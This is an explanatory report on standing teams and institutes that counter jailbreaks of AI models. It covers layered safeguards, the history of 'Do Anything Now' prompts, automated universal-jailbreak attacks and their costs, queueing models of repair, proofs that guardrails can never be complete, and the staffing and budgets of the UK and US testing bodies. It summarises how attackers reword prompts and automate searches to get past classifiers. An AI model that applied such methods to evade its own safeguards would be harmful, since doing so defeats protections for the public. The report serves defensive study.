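# Standing organisations that counter jailbreaks and other adaptive misuse of AI

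## Jailbreaks and the organisations that work against them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that bypasses its safeguards and gets it to do something its developer meant it to refuse. A safeguard is any measure that stops people from using a model for harm, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, or restricting who may log in. When developers block the jailbreaks they learn of, people who want to misuse models look for new ones. AI companies, governments and a few non-profits now employ permanent staff to counter jailbreaks.

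### What counts as a jailbreak

Kumari's *Explained*, a newspaper primer from November 2026, describes a simple refusal in which a user asks an assistant how to break into a computer system and the assistant declines. The assistant would normally help the same user secure a system. If the user rephrases the request and the assistant then supplies the instructions, the user has jailbroken it. Not all such tricks worry developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not try to block techniques that only get Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions the company gives it, because Anthropic publishes those anyway.

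Jailbreaks vary widely in breadth. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws forbidden answers to many different requests. A narrow jailbreak works for only one request or a few. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains why breadth matters for serious misuse involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A non-expert cannot check scientific answers, so the answers have to be reliable. Such a project also has many steps, and the model has to give detailed help with nearly all of them, whereas a narrow jailbreak leaves most of them unanswered.

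That reasoning is convincing for weapons that take months of work, but weaker for computer crime, where a single answer can do great damage. Anthropic's draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks allows for this. Graders may raise the score of a narrow technique if, for example, it has exposed a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

There is also no agreed threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal". Sharma and colleagues require success on the vast majority of requests in a domain. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models, sets the threshold at more than three quarters in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) refers to a majority, but its headline result concerns attacks that get a model to answer all eight test questions as fully as an unprotected model would.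 On one of the systems in that paper, testers in a paid programme found five attacks that each got answers to at least six of the eight questions in half the normal detail or more, and none that got full answers to all eight. By a simple majority rule, all five would probably count as universal. To interpret a claim that a model has "no known universal jailbreak", readers need to know which rule the testers used.

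Adaptive misuse is misuse in which people change their method in response to each defence, so blocking known jailbreaks one at a time is not enough to stop it.

### The layers a developer controls

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice among the large AI companies, describes developers as combining several safeguards because they expect each to fail sometimes. Some developers also filter training data to try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but much of that knowledge is also useful in medicine and computer security, and removing all of it would make the model much less useful. Most of the daily work against jailbreaks involves four other layers of safeguards.

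The innermost defence is refusal training. The developer trains the model on examples of requests it should decline, and rewards it for declining. This works well enough on plain requests but badly on disguised ones. In an automated test by Sharma and colleagues, a model with no further protection refused only 14% of jailbreak attempts.

Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that read the model's requests or answers and block those that look harmful. Adding them raised the refusal rate in the same test to over 95%. Sharma and colleagues built theirs from a list of rules in plain language, which allow explaining the properties of household chemicals, for instance, but not purifying restricted chemicals. They had a language model write example requests and answers for each rule, varied these by translation and paraphrase, and trained two classifiers on the result. One reads the request.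 The other reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, at every token (a word or piece of a word), how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. Once the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

The threshold is hard to set because harmless and harmful requests overlap. Developers usually block a band of probably harmless requests deliberately, so that fewer harmful ones slip through. Anthropic calls this band the safety margin, and made it wider for its Claude Fable 5 model than for earlier ones. A wider margin produces more false positives, meaning harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Classifiers also use computing power. The first version added 0.38 percentage points to the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused and almost 24% to the computing power needed to run the model. Cunningham and colleagues later got the share of traffic that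 their classifiers flagged down to 0.05%, partly by screening every exchange with a classifier that uses little computing power and passing only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more.

Monitoring accounts catches misuse that isn't visible in any single message. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic software that summarises individual interactions, then examines the summaries together for signs of misuse, such as an automated propaganda campaign whose separate messages all look innocent. Anthropic's staff can warn the account holder or close the account. They also watch hacker forums and social media for discussion of ways to misuse the model. Much of this happens after the model has answered, so it limits repeated misuse better than it prevents the first instance.

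The last layer controls who may use the model and which of its abilities they may use. Developers can verify identities, release a model in stages, or reserve some functions for approved users. Anthropic lets some customers use models without certain classifiers after staff have checked their legitimacy, record of following the rules and information security. This makes it less of a problem when classifiers block legitimate work, because a biologist or security tester with a real need can be exempted from them.

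Sharma and colleagues compare the arrangement to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice matters less if the next slice covers it. The connections between layers need testing too. One participant in their trial seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had flagged the harmful answer, and a programming error then let up to 128 more tokens through.

A developer can enforce its classifiers, monitoring and access rules only when it runs the model on machines it controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without them.

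### From "Do Anything Now" to layered classifiers

In ChatGPT's first months, jailbreaking was a hobby. The best-known jailbreak, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, was a block of text that users could add to almost any request, and it worked on subjects as different as hacking and pornography. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. Most of the 803 accounts that shared them posted only once, but 28 kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days, a clear early example of adaptive misuse.

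Defences at the time were weak. Five of the prompts succeeded in 95% of attempts against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. The best of the three add-on filters that Shen and colleagues tried lowered the success rate by only nine percentage points. OpenAI responded with an update in November 2023, after which about 71% of the collected prompts succeeded in less than 10% of attempts. Lightly rewording the strongest prompts then raised their success rate from 48% back up to 86%, so the update had blocked particular wordings more than the method behind them.

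These results come from models that are now several generations old, and the classifiers of 2025 were a real advance. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000, and after more than 3,000 estimated hours nobody had got full answers to all ten test questions. Cunningham and colleagues reported a similar result in January 2026 for a much cheaper system, after 1,700 hours. They add in a footnote that expert attackers outside the paid programme had found universal jailbreaks for an earlier variant, with substantial effort and automated tools. In April 2026, according to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Layered defences usually make jailbreaks much harder for most people to find on the best-protected models, but well-equipped specialists still find them.

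### What makes a unit a standing one

If people keep finding ways round each defence, someone has to be in place to respond. A standing unit is a team or body with permanent staff, its own budget and a mandate that outlasts any one model release or crisis. The mandate matters as much as the budget, because a team that needs permission to keep testing after launch is a project team, even if it is called a standing unit.

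The most common substitute for a standing organisation is a single test before release. It covers one version of a system, on one date, against the attacks the testers knew. Tests after release have the same limit if nobody repeats them. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes how investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, got past the safeguards of four popular chatbots in spring 2026, taking under twelve hours for each. Anthropic objected that the tests captured one point in time and had too few trials for statistical significance, and the auditors accepted this. Developers seem to have recognised the limits of a single test in their own work. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that they now test throughout development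 and rely less on one final check.

A two-month bounty that pays outsiders for jailbreaks attracts far more attackers than a company could employ, but its findings become outdated when the system changes. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues opened to attack refused too many harmless requests for ordinary use, and later versions were less strict. When Cunningham and colleagues ran further tests on classifiers of that generation, testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries, and four of the attacks got answers to every test question in at least half the normal detail. The two trials used different questions, and the classifiers guarded different models, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a good result for a strict prototype is weak evidence of how well the less strict product that customers get will resist attack.

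A group that officials assemble in a crisis starts work when the decision is already due. CNAS argues for a permanent government process for this reason. Its argument follows the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when officials and Anthropic could not agree on how serious the reported jailbreak was.

Four kinds of organisation do standing work of this sort:

- A developer's safeguards team sits inside the company that makes the model; Anthropic's includes specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, and Anthropic added a research team for jailbreaks and monitoring after it had released its first classifiers.
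- A government institute tests models for the state, as the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did when they attacked successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers, a collaboration that the company describes in Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.
- An industry forum brings rival developers together, and the main example is the Frontier Model Forum, which had Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as its founding companies in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.
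- An independent testing organisation, such as FAR.AI, belongs to neither industry nor government and can publish results that compare one company's safeguards with another's.

Only the developer's team can change the model or its classifiers. The other organisations can find a weakness, describe it and press the developer to fix it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, FAR.AI's head, Gleave, complains that developers listen to his organisation but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables and never guarantee that they will act.

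### The cycle of work

A unit's work has six steps: finding jailbreaks, receiving reports, grading, fixing, sharing and measuring. Red teams look for jailbreaks by attacking a system with its owner's consent, and analysts look for them in real traffic. Outsiders also find jailbreaks, so the unit needs a way to receive their reports. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) offers a public form for universal jailbreaks that concern biological threats. The company takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers submit flaws to companies.

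Staff then have to reproduce and grade the jailbreaks reported to them, because a large developer will get more reports than it can treat as emergencies. The Frontier Model Forum published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks in November 2026. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how wide a range of tasks it opens up, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The grade should determine the fix, which may range from patching one technique to withdrawing public access.

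Sharing information about jailbreaks matters because a weakness in one company's model may exist in another's, and because a user whom one model refuses can try another. For this reason, CNAS proposes that the American government test each reported jailbreak against models across the industry.

The unit would most like to measure exposure time, the time from when an attacker first has a working jailbreak to when the developer blocks it. Attackers seldom announce themselves, so units usually can't tell when that period began and rely on substitutes. One is the amount of work a tester needs to find a new jailbreak. On the older classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues examined, testers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each of the four attacks that got answers to every question. On the replacement, testers found one such attack, and it took 100 hours. The replacement was a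 new system with its own weaknesses, and the red team had to start over on it.

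## Why attackers can iterate faster than defenders can patch

When a developer replaces a classifier, attackers and the developer's own red team both have to start over. Starting over is much easier for attackers, who lose very little when an attempt fails. An attacker who fails ninety-nine times and succeeds once has a working jailbreak. A developer that releases a bad repair either leaves the jailbreak working or blocks innocent customers.

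### What another attempt costs each side

Attackers can automate trial and error. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in February 2026, reports a fully automated attack that found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's classifiers with about 660,000 queries, at a cost of roughly $330.

The $330 covers only running the attack. The institute spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Labour is nearly the whole cost for the first person to build such a tool, but anyone who got a finished copy would pay only to run it. The institute therefore withheld the code and some of the details.

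Attackers also get to see how a defence behaves before they choose a method. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used a lot of computing power, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how easily, and they tested each defence on its own. Their result is therefore strong evidence against trusting a defence that has only been tested against old attacks, but weaker evidence about products that combine several layers of defence and watch for suspicious accounts.

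The developer has to notice the jailbreak, reproduce it, repair the safeguard, and then test and release the repair. Noticing can take a long time because a working jailbreak gets past the classifier without triggering an alert.

Jailbreaks are harder to reproduce than most software faults because models answer partly at random. The same prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next. This also makes repairs harder to check. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, point out that one successful retest cannot establish reliable protection for such a system. If a jailbreak still gets through one time in twenty after the repair, a single retest will miss it 95% of the time, and staff would need 59 clean attempts in a row to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

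Staff also have to check that the repair hasn't damaged anything else. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing list of attacks that every later version must block, and another of harmless requests that every later version must let through. The list of attacks guards against updates that undo earlier repairs. The list of harmless requests is needed because a filter that blocked everything would pass the first test. On a service with ten million harmless requests a day, a repair that wrongly blocks an extra 0.1% of them turns away 10,000 requests daily. Attackers have no comparable reason to test carefully before trying an attack.

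An attacker can finish before a more skilled defender if the attacker has fewer steps to complete. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI release and software patching, defenders succeed more often per round than attackers but lose that advantage because they have more steps. For example, a hypothetical defender with five steps and an 80% chance of completing one each round would need 6.25 rounds on average, while an attacker with two steps and a 40% chance would need five.

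### What favours the defender

A developer that runs its own model can protect every copy of the service by changing a classifier once. Users install nothing and never see the classifier's code. With ordinary software, customers have to install each patch, and attackers can compare the patched program with the old one to find the flaw. *The Oracle's Gambit* includes this method in its model.

That protection doesn't extend to other companies' models, which an attacker can turn to instead. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold.

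A developer also sees the traffic, and an attack that needs hundreds of thousands of queries is very conspicuous, even though it costs little. UK AISI ran its attack on accounts that were exempt from bans, and it expects that the company would have closed ordinary accounts after repeated flags. If, for example, half of the 660,000 queries were flagged and the developer closed each account after 100 flags, the attacker would go through 3,300 accounts. Getting those accounts would probably cost far more than the queries. UK AISI recommends this kind of monitoring because it doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough.

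Account bans work less well against a skilled person who needs only a few dozen attempts, or who does most of the preparation on a different model. They are also less effective when banned users can easily open new accounts. Even so, the $330 attack is a much smaller threat to a developer that monitors its traffic than to one that judges every message separately.

### A simple model of open jailbreaks

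The number of jailbreaks open at any moment depends on how fast attackers find them and how long defenders take to close them. If attackers find new jailbreaks for a model at an average rate *r*, and each stays open for an exposure time *T*, then on average *r* × *T* are open at once. In a hypothetical case where attackers find four a month and each stays open for 15 days, or half a month, two are open on average.

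An average of two does not mean that there are always two. If jailbreaks arrive at random and independently of one another (statisticians call this a Poisson process), the chance that none is open at a given moment is e^(−*rT*), where e is about 2.718. With four new jailbreaks a month, the results are:

| Exposure time | Average number open | Chance that none is open |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4 | 2% |
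| 15 days | 2 | 14% |
| 7 days | 0.9 | 39% |
| 1 day | 0.13 | 88% |

This unit would have to cut exposure to a little over nine hours to have no open jailbreak 95% of the time. That looks out of reach if a person has to reproduce each jailbreak and test each repair.

Faster repair also shortens only part of the exposure time. If the 15 days consist of 12 before the unit learns of the jailbreak and three for the repair, halving the repair time lowers the average number of open jailbreaks from 2 to 1.8, while halving the detection time lowers it to 1.2. A unit in this position should spend its next dollar on monitoring, although its managers will find repair time much easier to measure.

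The other way to improve the result is to lower *r*. A repair that blocks a whole class of jailbreaks also prevents the ones attackers would have found next. If such repairs cut new arrivals from four a month to one, then with an exposure time of 15 days, an average of 0.5 jailbreaks are open at any time, and the chance that none is open rises from 14% to 61%.

Majumdar and Chavan calculate how much class-wide repairs can help. In one of their examples, testers draw one attack at random each round from a fixed set and repair it. For 100 attacks in ten families of ten, their formula gives an average of about 519 rounds to fix them all if each repair covers only the attack drawn, because testers keep drawing attacks they have already fixed. If each repair covers the whole family, the average falls to about 29 rounds.

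Developers often patch only the exact wording of a widely circulated jailbreak, leaving the same mechanism to work in a new form. A patch like this barely changes *r*. Because public jailbreaks are often patched this way, Timm and colleagues reworked them before using them in tests. Developers try to do better with rapid-response training, which trains a classifier on many variants of a newly found jailbreak.

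The calculation so far assumes that the unit has enough staff to fix every jailbreak that arrives. If four arrive each month and the unit can fix only three, the backlog grows by one a month. After a year, twelve are waiting, and a new one handled in order will wait four months. *T* keeps rising, so the unit no longer has a stable exposure time to report.

A unit also needs more capacity than the average arrival rate, because work arrives unevenly and some repairs take longer than others. In the standard textbook model of a queue, with one repair at a time and random repair times, a unit that could fix five a month when four arrive would have four open on average, each for about a month. Capacity for six reduces this to two, each open for about 15 days, and capacity for eight reduces it to one, open for about a week. Staff who are idle some of the time may therefore be providing the spare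 capacity that keeps the backlog short.

Software security gives some idea of where jailbreak defenders will be slowed. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that AI makes it easy for defenders to find possible flaws, which moves the bottleneck to checking reports, writing patches and releasing them. All three authors have ties to security companies, but their example is public. Mozilla reported that an Anthropic model had identified 271 bugs for one version of Firefox, and Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April 2026. A well-staffed defender can evidently increase its output a lot. It is unclear whether jailbreak repairs can speed up as much, because a programmer can correct a faulty line of code directly, whereas retraining a classifier may change how it handles requests the repair was not meant to affect.

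The model rests on several assumptions that will not hold exactly:

- The rate *r* stays steady. In practice it changes when attackers learn a new method or a developer releases a new model, and CNAS describes the advantage as having passed back and forth between attackers and defenders.
- Jailbreaks arrive independently. If the same four a month arrived together in one batch, the average number open over 15 days would still be two, but the chance that none is open would rise to 61%, with worse moments in between.
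- Repairs last, and the exposure time of one jailbreak does not depend on how many others are open. A busy unit breaks the second part of this assumption, so the percentages in the table don't carry over to the queue.
- All jailbreaks count the same. One universal jailbreak for biological weapons obviously matters more than several narrow ones that produce rude jokes.

### Vassilev's proof about fixed guardrails

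*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) offers a proof that no finite set of guardrails can bring *r* down to zero by blocking every way through. Vassilev is a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. His method comes from the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no finite set of rules is enough to prove every true statement in mathematics.

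Vassilev treats all of a system's guardrails together as a "checker", a procedure that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If prompts can be of any length, a policy forbids infinitely many of them, because adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt gives a longer prompt that the policy also forbids.
2. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is more than *n* bits long". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
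3. Suppose that the checker could verify the statement for at least one of these prompts. Someone could then write a program that searches through forbidden prompts and possible proofs, shortest first, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. The search program is short. Only the number *n* varies, and writing it down takes about log₂ *n* bits, which is 20 bits for a million. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
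5. A program shorter than *n* bits has now produced a prompt that supposedly no program so short can produce. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even where it is true.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, which goes further than the steps of the proof. The checker in the proof cannot verify a fact about the length of computer programs, but Vassilev doesn't explain why a guardrail that cannot verify this fact about a prompt must let the prompt through. A guardrail could block every prompt, though it would then be useless, so the claim seems to need the further condition that the system must still answer harmless requests.

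*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) examines guardrails that sit between an AI agent and the computer it operates, and decide which programs may run. It shows that if danger depends on what a program does, no algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. A developer who accepts these false positives can block every dangerous program, but the agent becomes less useful. The paper also proves that no finite blacklist can cover every dangerous program, because there are infinitely many.

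Real models accept prompts of limited length, so the number of possible prompts is finite and a long enough list could in theory classify them all. Vassilev argues that this is impractical because the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is now so large that Earth doesn't have enough resources to test every string that would fit in it. This argument is more convincing than his second theorem, which also covers prompts of limited length. In one of the theorem's two cases, the checker fails to verify the statement only because the statement is false, and that failure doesn't show that any prompt was missed.

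Reingold, Rothblum and their co-authors (2025) show that some possible language models have no computationally efficient prompt filter. The result doesn't settle whether the models now on sale are among them.

Someone running a unit needs only a weaker claim than Vassilev's: nobody can certify in advance that a useful safeguard has no vulnerabilities. Test results are consistent with this. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK institute had broken every leading model it tested, although the time needed for some had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

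### Making attacks cost more than attackers can spend

A prompt that works can exist and still be hard to find. Every combination lock has a combination that opens it, but locks are useful because trying every combination takes too long. Vassilev likewise notes that the proof of his own theorem does not give attackers a method for building a prompt, and that a prompt that beat the old guardrails may fail against updated ones.

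He therefore proposes continuous work instead of a single round of hardening. NIST describes three parts to this: red teams that constantly search for new adversarial prompts, guardrail updates that respond to what they find, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, by the advocacy group ARI, similarly defines good security as making attacks difficult, expensive or risky enough that most adversaries avoid them or fail.

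Phone security shows that defences can make attacks expensive without being flawless. Nobody has proved that an iPhone is free of flaws, yet Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for working attacks that exploited unknown ones. Prices had multiplied as manufacturers hardened their products. Those are market prices for exclusive, reliable tools, so they aren't directly comparable with the $330 that the UK institute paid in running costs. But the gap is so wide that AI safeguards probably have a long way to go before cost alone deters a capable attacker.

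Majumdar and Chavan give a more formal answer to Vassilev, in which the defender can update the guardrails. They prove that the defender will eventually block every attack in a fixed, finite set if each unblocked attack always has at least some minimum chance of discovery, every discovery leads to a working repair, and later updates preserve earlier repairs. If there are 1,000 attacks, each with at least a 1% chance of discovery in every round of testing, about 990 rounds are enough to block them all with 95% probability.

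The result changes when the set of possible attacks keeps growing, as it does when developers give models longer context windows or new tools. The defender still blocks each attack eventually, but there may never be a time when all of them are blocked. This matches the experience of units that fix everything on their list and then receive another report. The phrase "eventually secure" can also mislead, because an attacker needs only one hole that is open today.

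Their paper then asks when an attacker would give up. The attacker and the defender race to find the same flaw. If the attacker wins, the flaw is useful until the defender repairs it. Let *m* be the rate at which the defender finds flaws ahead of attackers, and μ the rate of repair after an attack has begun, so that an exploited flaw lasts 1/μ on average. Let *v* be what the flaw is worth to the attacker per unit of time, *k* the rate at which the attacker finds flaws per unit of effort, and *c* the cost of that effort. A small amount of effort wins the race with a probability of about *k*/*m* per unit, and winning is worth *v*/μ. Attacking doesn't pay when

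*m* × μ ≥ *v* × *k* / *c*.

Deterrence depends on the speed of discovery multiplied by the speed of repair, so a defender who doubles both makes attacks four times harder to justify. But if automation makes attackers ten times more productive at the same cost per unit of effort, a defender who was only just deterring them has to increase the product of the two speeds tenfold, for instance by making discovery and repair each a little over three times faster.

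Deterring attacks may cost more than it saves. In a numerical example with invented values, Majumdar and Chavan compare a defender who can invest only in discovery with one who can also pay for faster repair. When attacks are very cheap, the second defender does best by putting all the extra money into repair. The expected time under attack falls from 0.79 to 0.30 units, and total cost, including losses, falls from 6.57 to 4.10. When attacks are twice as expensive, both defenders face a 58% chance of a successful attack, but the second spends less than half as much time under attack.

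These calculations fit an attacker who profits for as long as a jailbreak works, such as a criminal group that uses a model every day to write malware. They fit much less well when a single answer is enough to do the damage, because closing the jailbreak afterwards doesn't take the answer back. A group that wants to kill large numbers of people may also value success so highly that no realistic speed of discovery and repair would deter it. Against such attackers, a unit has to find the jailbreak first or keep them from accessing the model.

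## Setting up, staffing and paying for a standing unit

To find jailbreaks before attackers do, a unit needs skilled people, access to the models and a way to get its findings acted on. How much of each it has depends largely on whether it is inside or outside an AI company.

### Inside the company or outside it

A team inside the company can change the product, read the traffic and find out how colleagues trained the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company trained a new classifier within three weeks of a US government order that followed a reported jailbreak.

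The drawback is that the team answers to an employer that earns money from releases and loses customers over false positives. In this case Anthropic accepted a new classifier that flags more harmless coding requests than the old one, but it did so while the government's export controls were keeping the model offline. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what a safeguards team can persuade its managers to accept under normal conditions. A company can reduce the conflict by having the head of the unit report to someone who isn't responsible for launches, though that person still works for the company.

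Rishi Sunak set up the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) as prime minister in November 2023. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he argues that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The institute's staff work outside the companies whose models they attack, but they report to ministers. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes the institute as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The institute's researchers also see less than company insiders do, because the companies don't disclose how they train their leading models.

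US lawmakers have been discussing where in government to house the equivalent American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though no move seems likely soon. CAISI is currently part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the alternatives as another office in Commerce, a standalone agency within the department, or a move to the Department of Energy, War or State. The argument for leaving Commerce is that its mission to promote economic growth can conflict with a tester's duty to report bad news about an American product. Energy has national-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, while War has more expertise in military use and State in diplomacy.

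The centre has not been moved to the White House, but its officials now report to an office there. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, described the arrangement as recent and informal, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). The centre has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money.

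The critics' worry seems the more serious for a testing body, because a test result is of little use if readers suspect that officials have softened it. The centre has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can't check whether they have.

AI companies can also hire private firms to test their models, an idea the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted. These testing firms may have excellent staff, but the Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit their access or do without their evaluations. Like other outsiders, the firms don't control the product, but they also depend partly on the company that hires them.

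### Authority to order a repair

UK AISI has no regulatory power. Nobody in the US federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to the American centre either. Its staff seem to have tested Fable 5 days before the model went offline, but Transformer found that their evaluations had little influence on what the government did.

The obvious criticism of an institute of this kind is that it can warn of danger but has no power to act. Britain's announcements in October 2026 did little to address this. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objects that the plans contain no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Even a duty to report incidents was only under consideration, and it might fall on operators of essential services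 that suffer an attack rather than on AI companies.

Defenders of the institute reply that companies do fix what it reports. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, told The New York Times that companies "try to fix it" and then report back. Anthropic's account supports him. The company said government testers had built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and that it was using the result to improve its safeguards. The testers also found blind spots in its filters, which Anthropic then improved.

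That is good evidence that reports from an institute can lead to repairs, but weaker evidence that they usually do. Both accounts come from parties to a voluntary arrangement, and neither gives the share of findings that companies repaired or how long they took. FAR.AI complains that developers dispute its findings and set their own timetables, which suggests that other testers have a harder time. A government institute may get better treatment partly because ministers could legislate if companies ignored it.

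An institute can also have influence without legal power. Transformer reports that UK AISI feeds its findings to regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also served as the prime minister's AI adviser. The documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the US centre. But the companies decide what goes into those documents, and Anthropic had credited both bodies with helping to improve its earlier safeguards.

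An institute with the power to order repairs would have to defend its orders against companies with good lawyers, and companies might hand over no more than the law required. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, credits "trusted relationships" for the range of models it can test. A weaker power might preserve more of that trust. For example, a law could require a developer to respond to every serious finding by a fixed date, either by making a repair or by explaining in writing why it had not.

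American proposals would also require fairly little of developers. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the centre license independent auditors. Large developers would need to have one, but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. In October 2026 a new White House task force told developers that they must report security incidents, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). This duty is useful, but it doesn't require developers to fix the weakness behind an incident. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* says the task force answers directly to the president and his chief of staff.

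### Who works there

The New York Times put UK AISI's staff at roughly 100 in May 2026, recruited from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the US centre, which would put the US figure at about 30.

Only some of these people work on jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes a Safeguards Analysis team that studies how to protect models that companies host, stop outsiders from corrupting a model through the data it reads, and limit misuse of open-weight models. Other teams study whether developers could lose control of an AI system. A comparison between the institute and a company's safeguards team should therefore include only the teams that do the same work.

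Pay is the institute's main difficulty in hiring. Except for senior leaders, its staff can earn at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. The institute could probably afford to pay a few scarce specialists much more if the rules allowed it. If all 100 employees earned the maximum, their salaries would come to £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the £60 million a year that the government plans to spend on the institute. That budget also has to cover pensions, payroll taxes, computing and research grants.

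Instead, the institute relies on people who are willing to serve for a while, which some of them call a "tour of duty". In FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, uses the same phrase for what the American centre needs.

Short tours bring in people who know how current models work, and people may accept a low salary for two years that they wouldn't accept for twenty. But if everyone stays for two years and needs six months to learn the job, the unit spends a quarter of its working time on learning. Turnover probably harms red-teaming less than grading, because a newcomer may bring a new attack, whereas a grader needs to remember how colleagues judged similar cases.

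Recruits from industry also bring conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the UK institute and chairs it, had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. In April 2026 the White House forced out the American centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, which cites the Washington Post, officials had realised that he used to work for Anthropic. Requiring recruits to sell their shares doesn't resolve concerns about their past jobs. But a government that refuses to hire former employees of the leading companies will lose many of the people who know how those companies' safeguards work.

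Grants bring in researchers who don't want to join the civil service. UK AISI's Challenge Fund offers academics and non-profits up to £200,000 each. Grants suit research into better defences, which can take months, but they don't help much with urgent work such as reproducing a jailbreak within a day.

A company avoids most of these problems. It can match its competitors' pay and move an experienced engineer from another team within days. But the engineer may own shares in the company and so have a financial interest in a successful launch.

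### Who pays, and for how long

The New York Times describes UK AISI as having £360 million of government money, but doesn't give the period it covers. It can't be an annual budget, because the official plan in DSIT (2025) allots £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, a total of £306 million over five years. The £360 million may include earlier spending.

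HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million of government money in autumn 2026. If the whole amount falls within the four years from 2026/27, it raises planned spending for those years from £240 million to £360 million. The newspaper printed its matching figure five months earlier, so the match is presumably a coincidence.

The 2025 plan was meant to maintain current operations, but a flat budget of £60 million a year doesn't quite do that, because prices rise. With inflation of 2% a year, £60 million in the last year would buy what about £56.5 million buys in the first. Even so, a multi-year budget lets managers offer long contracts and order computing time in advance.

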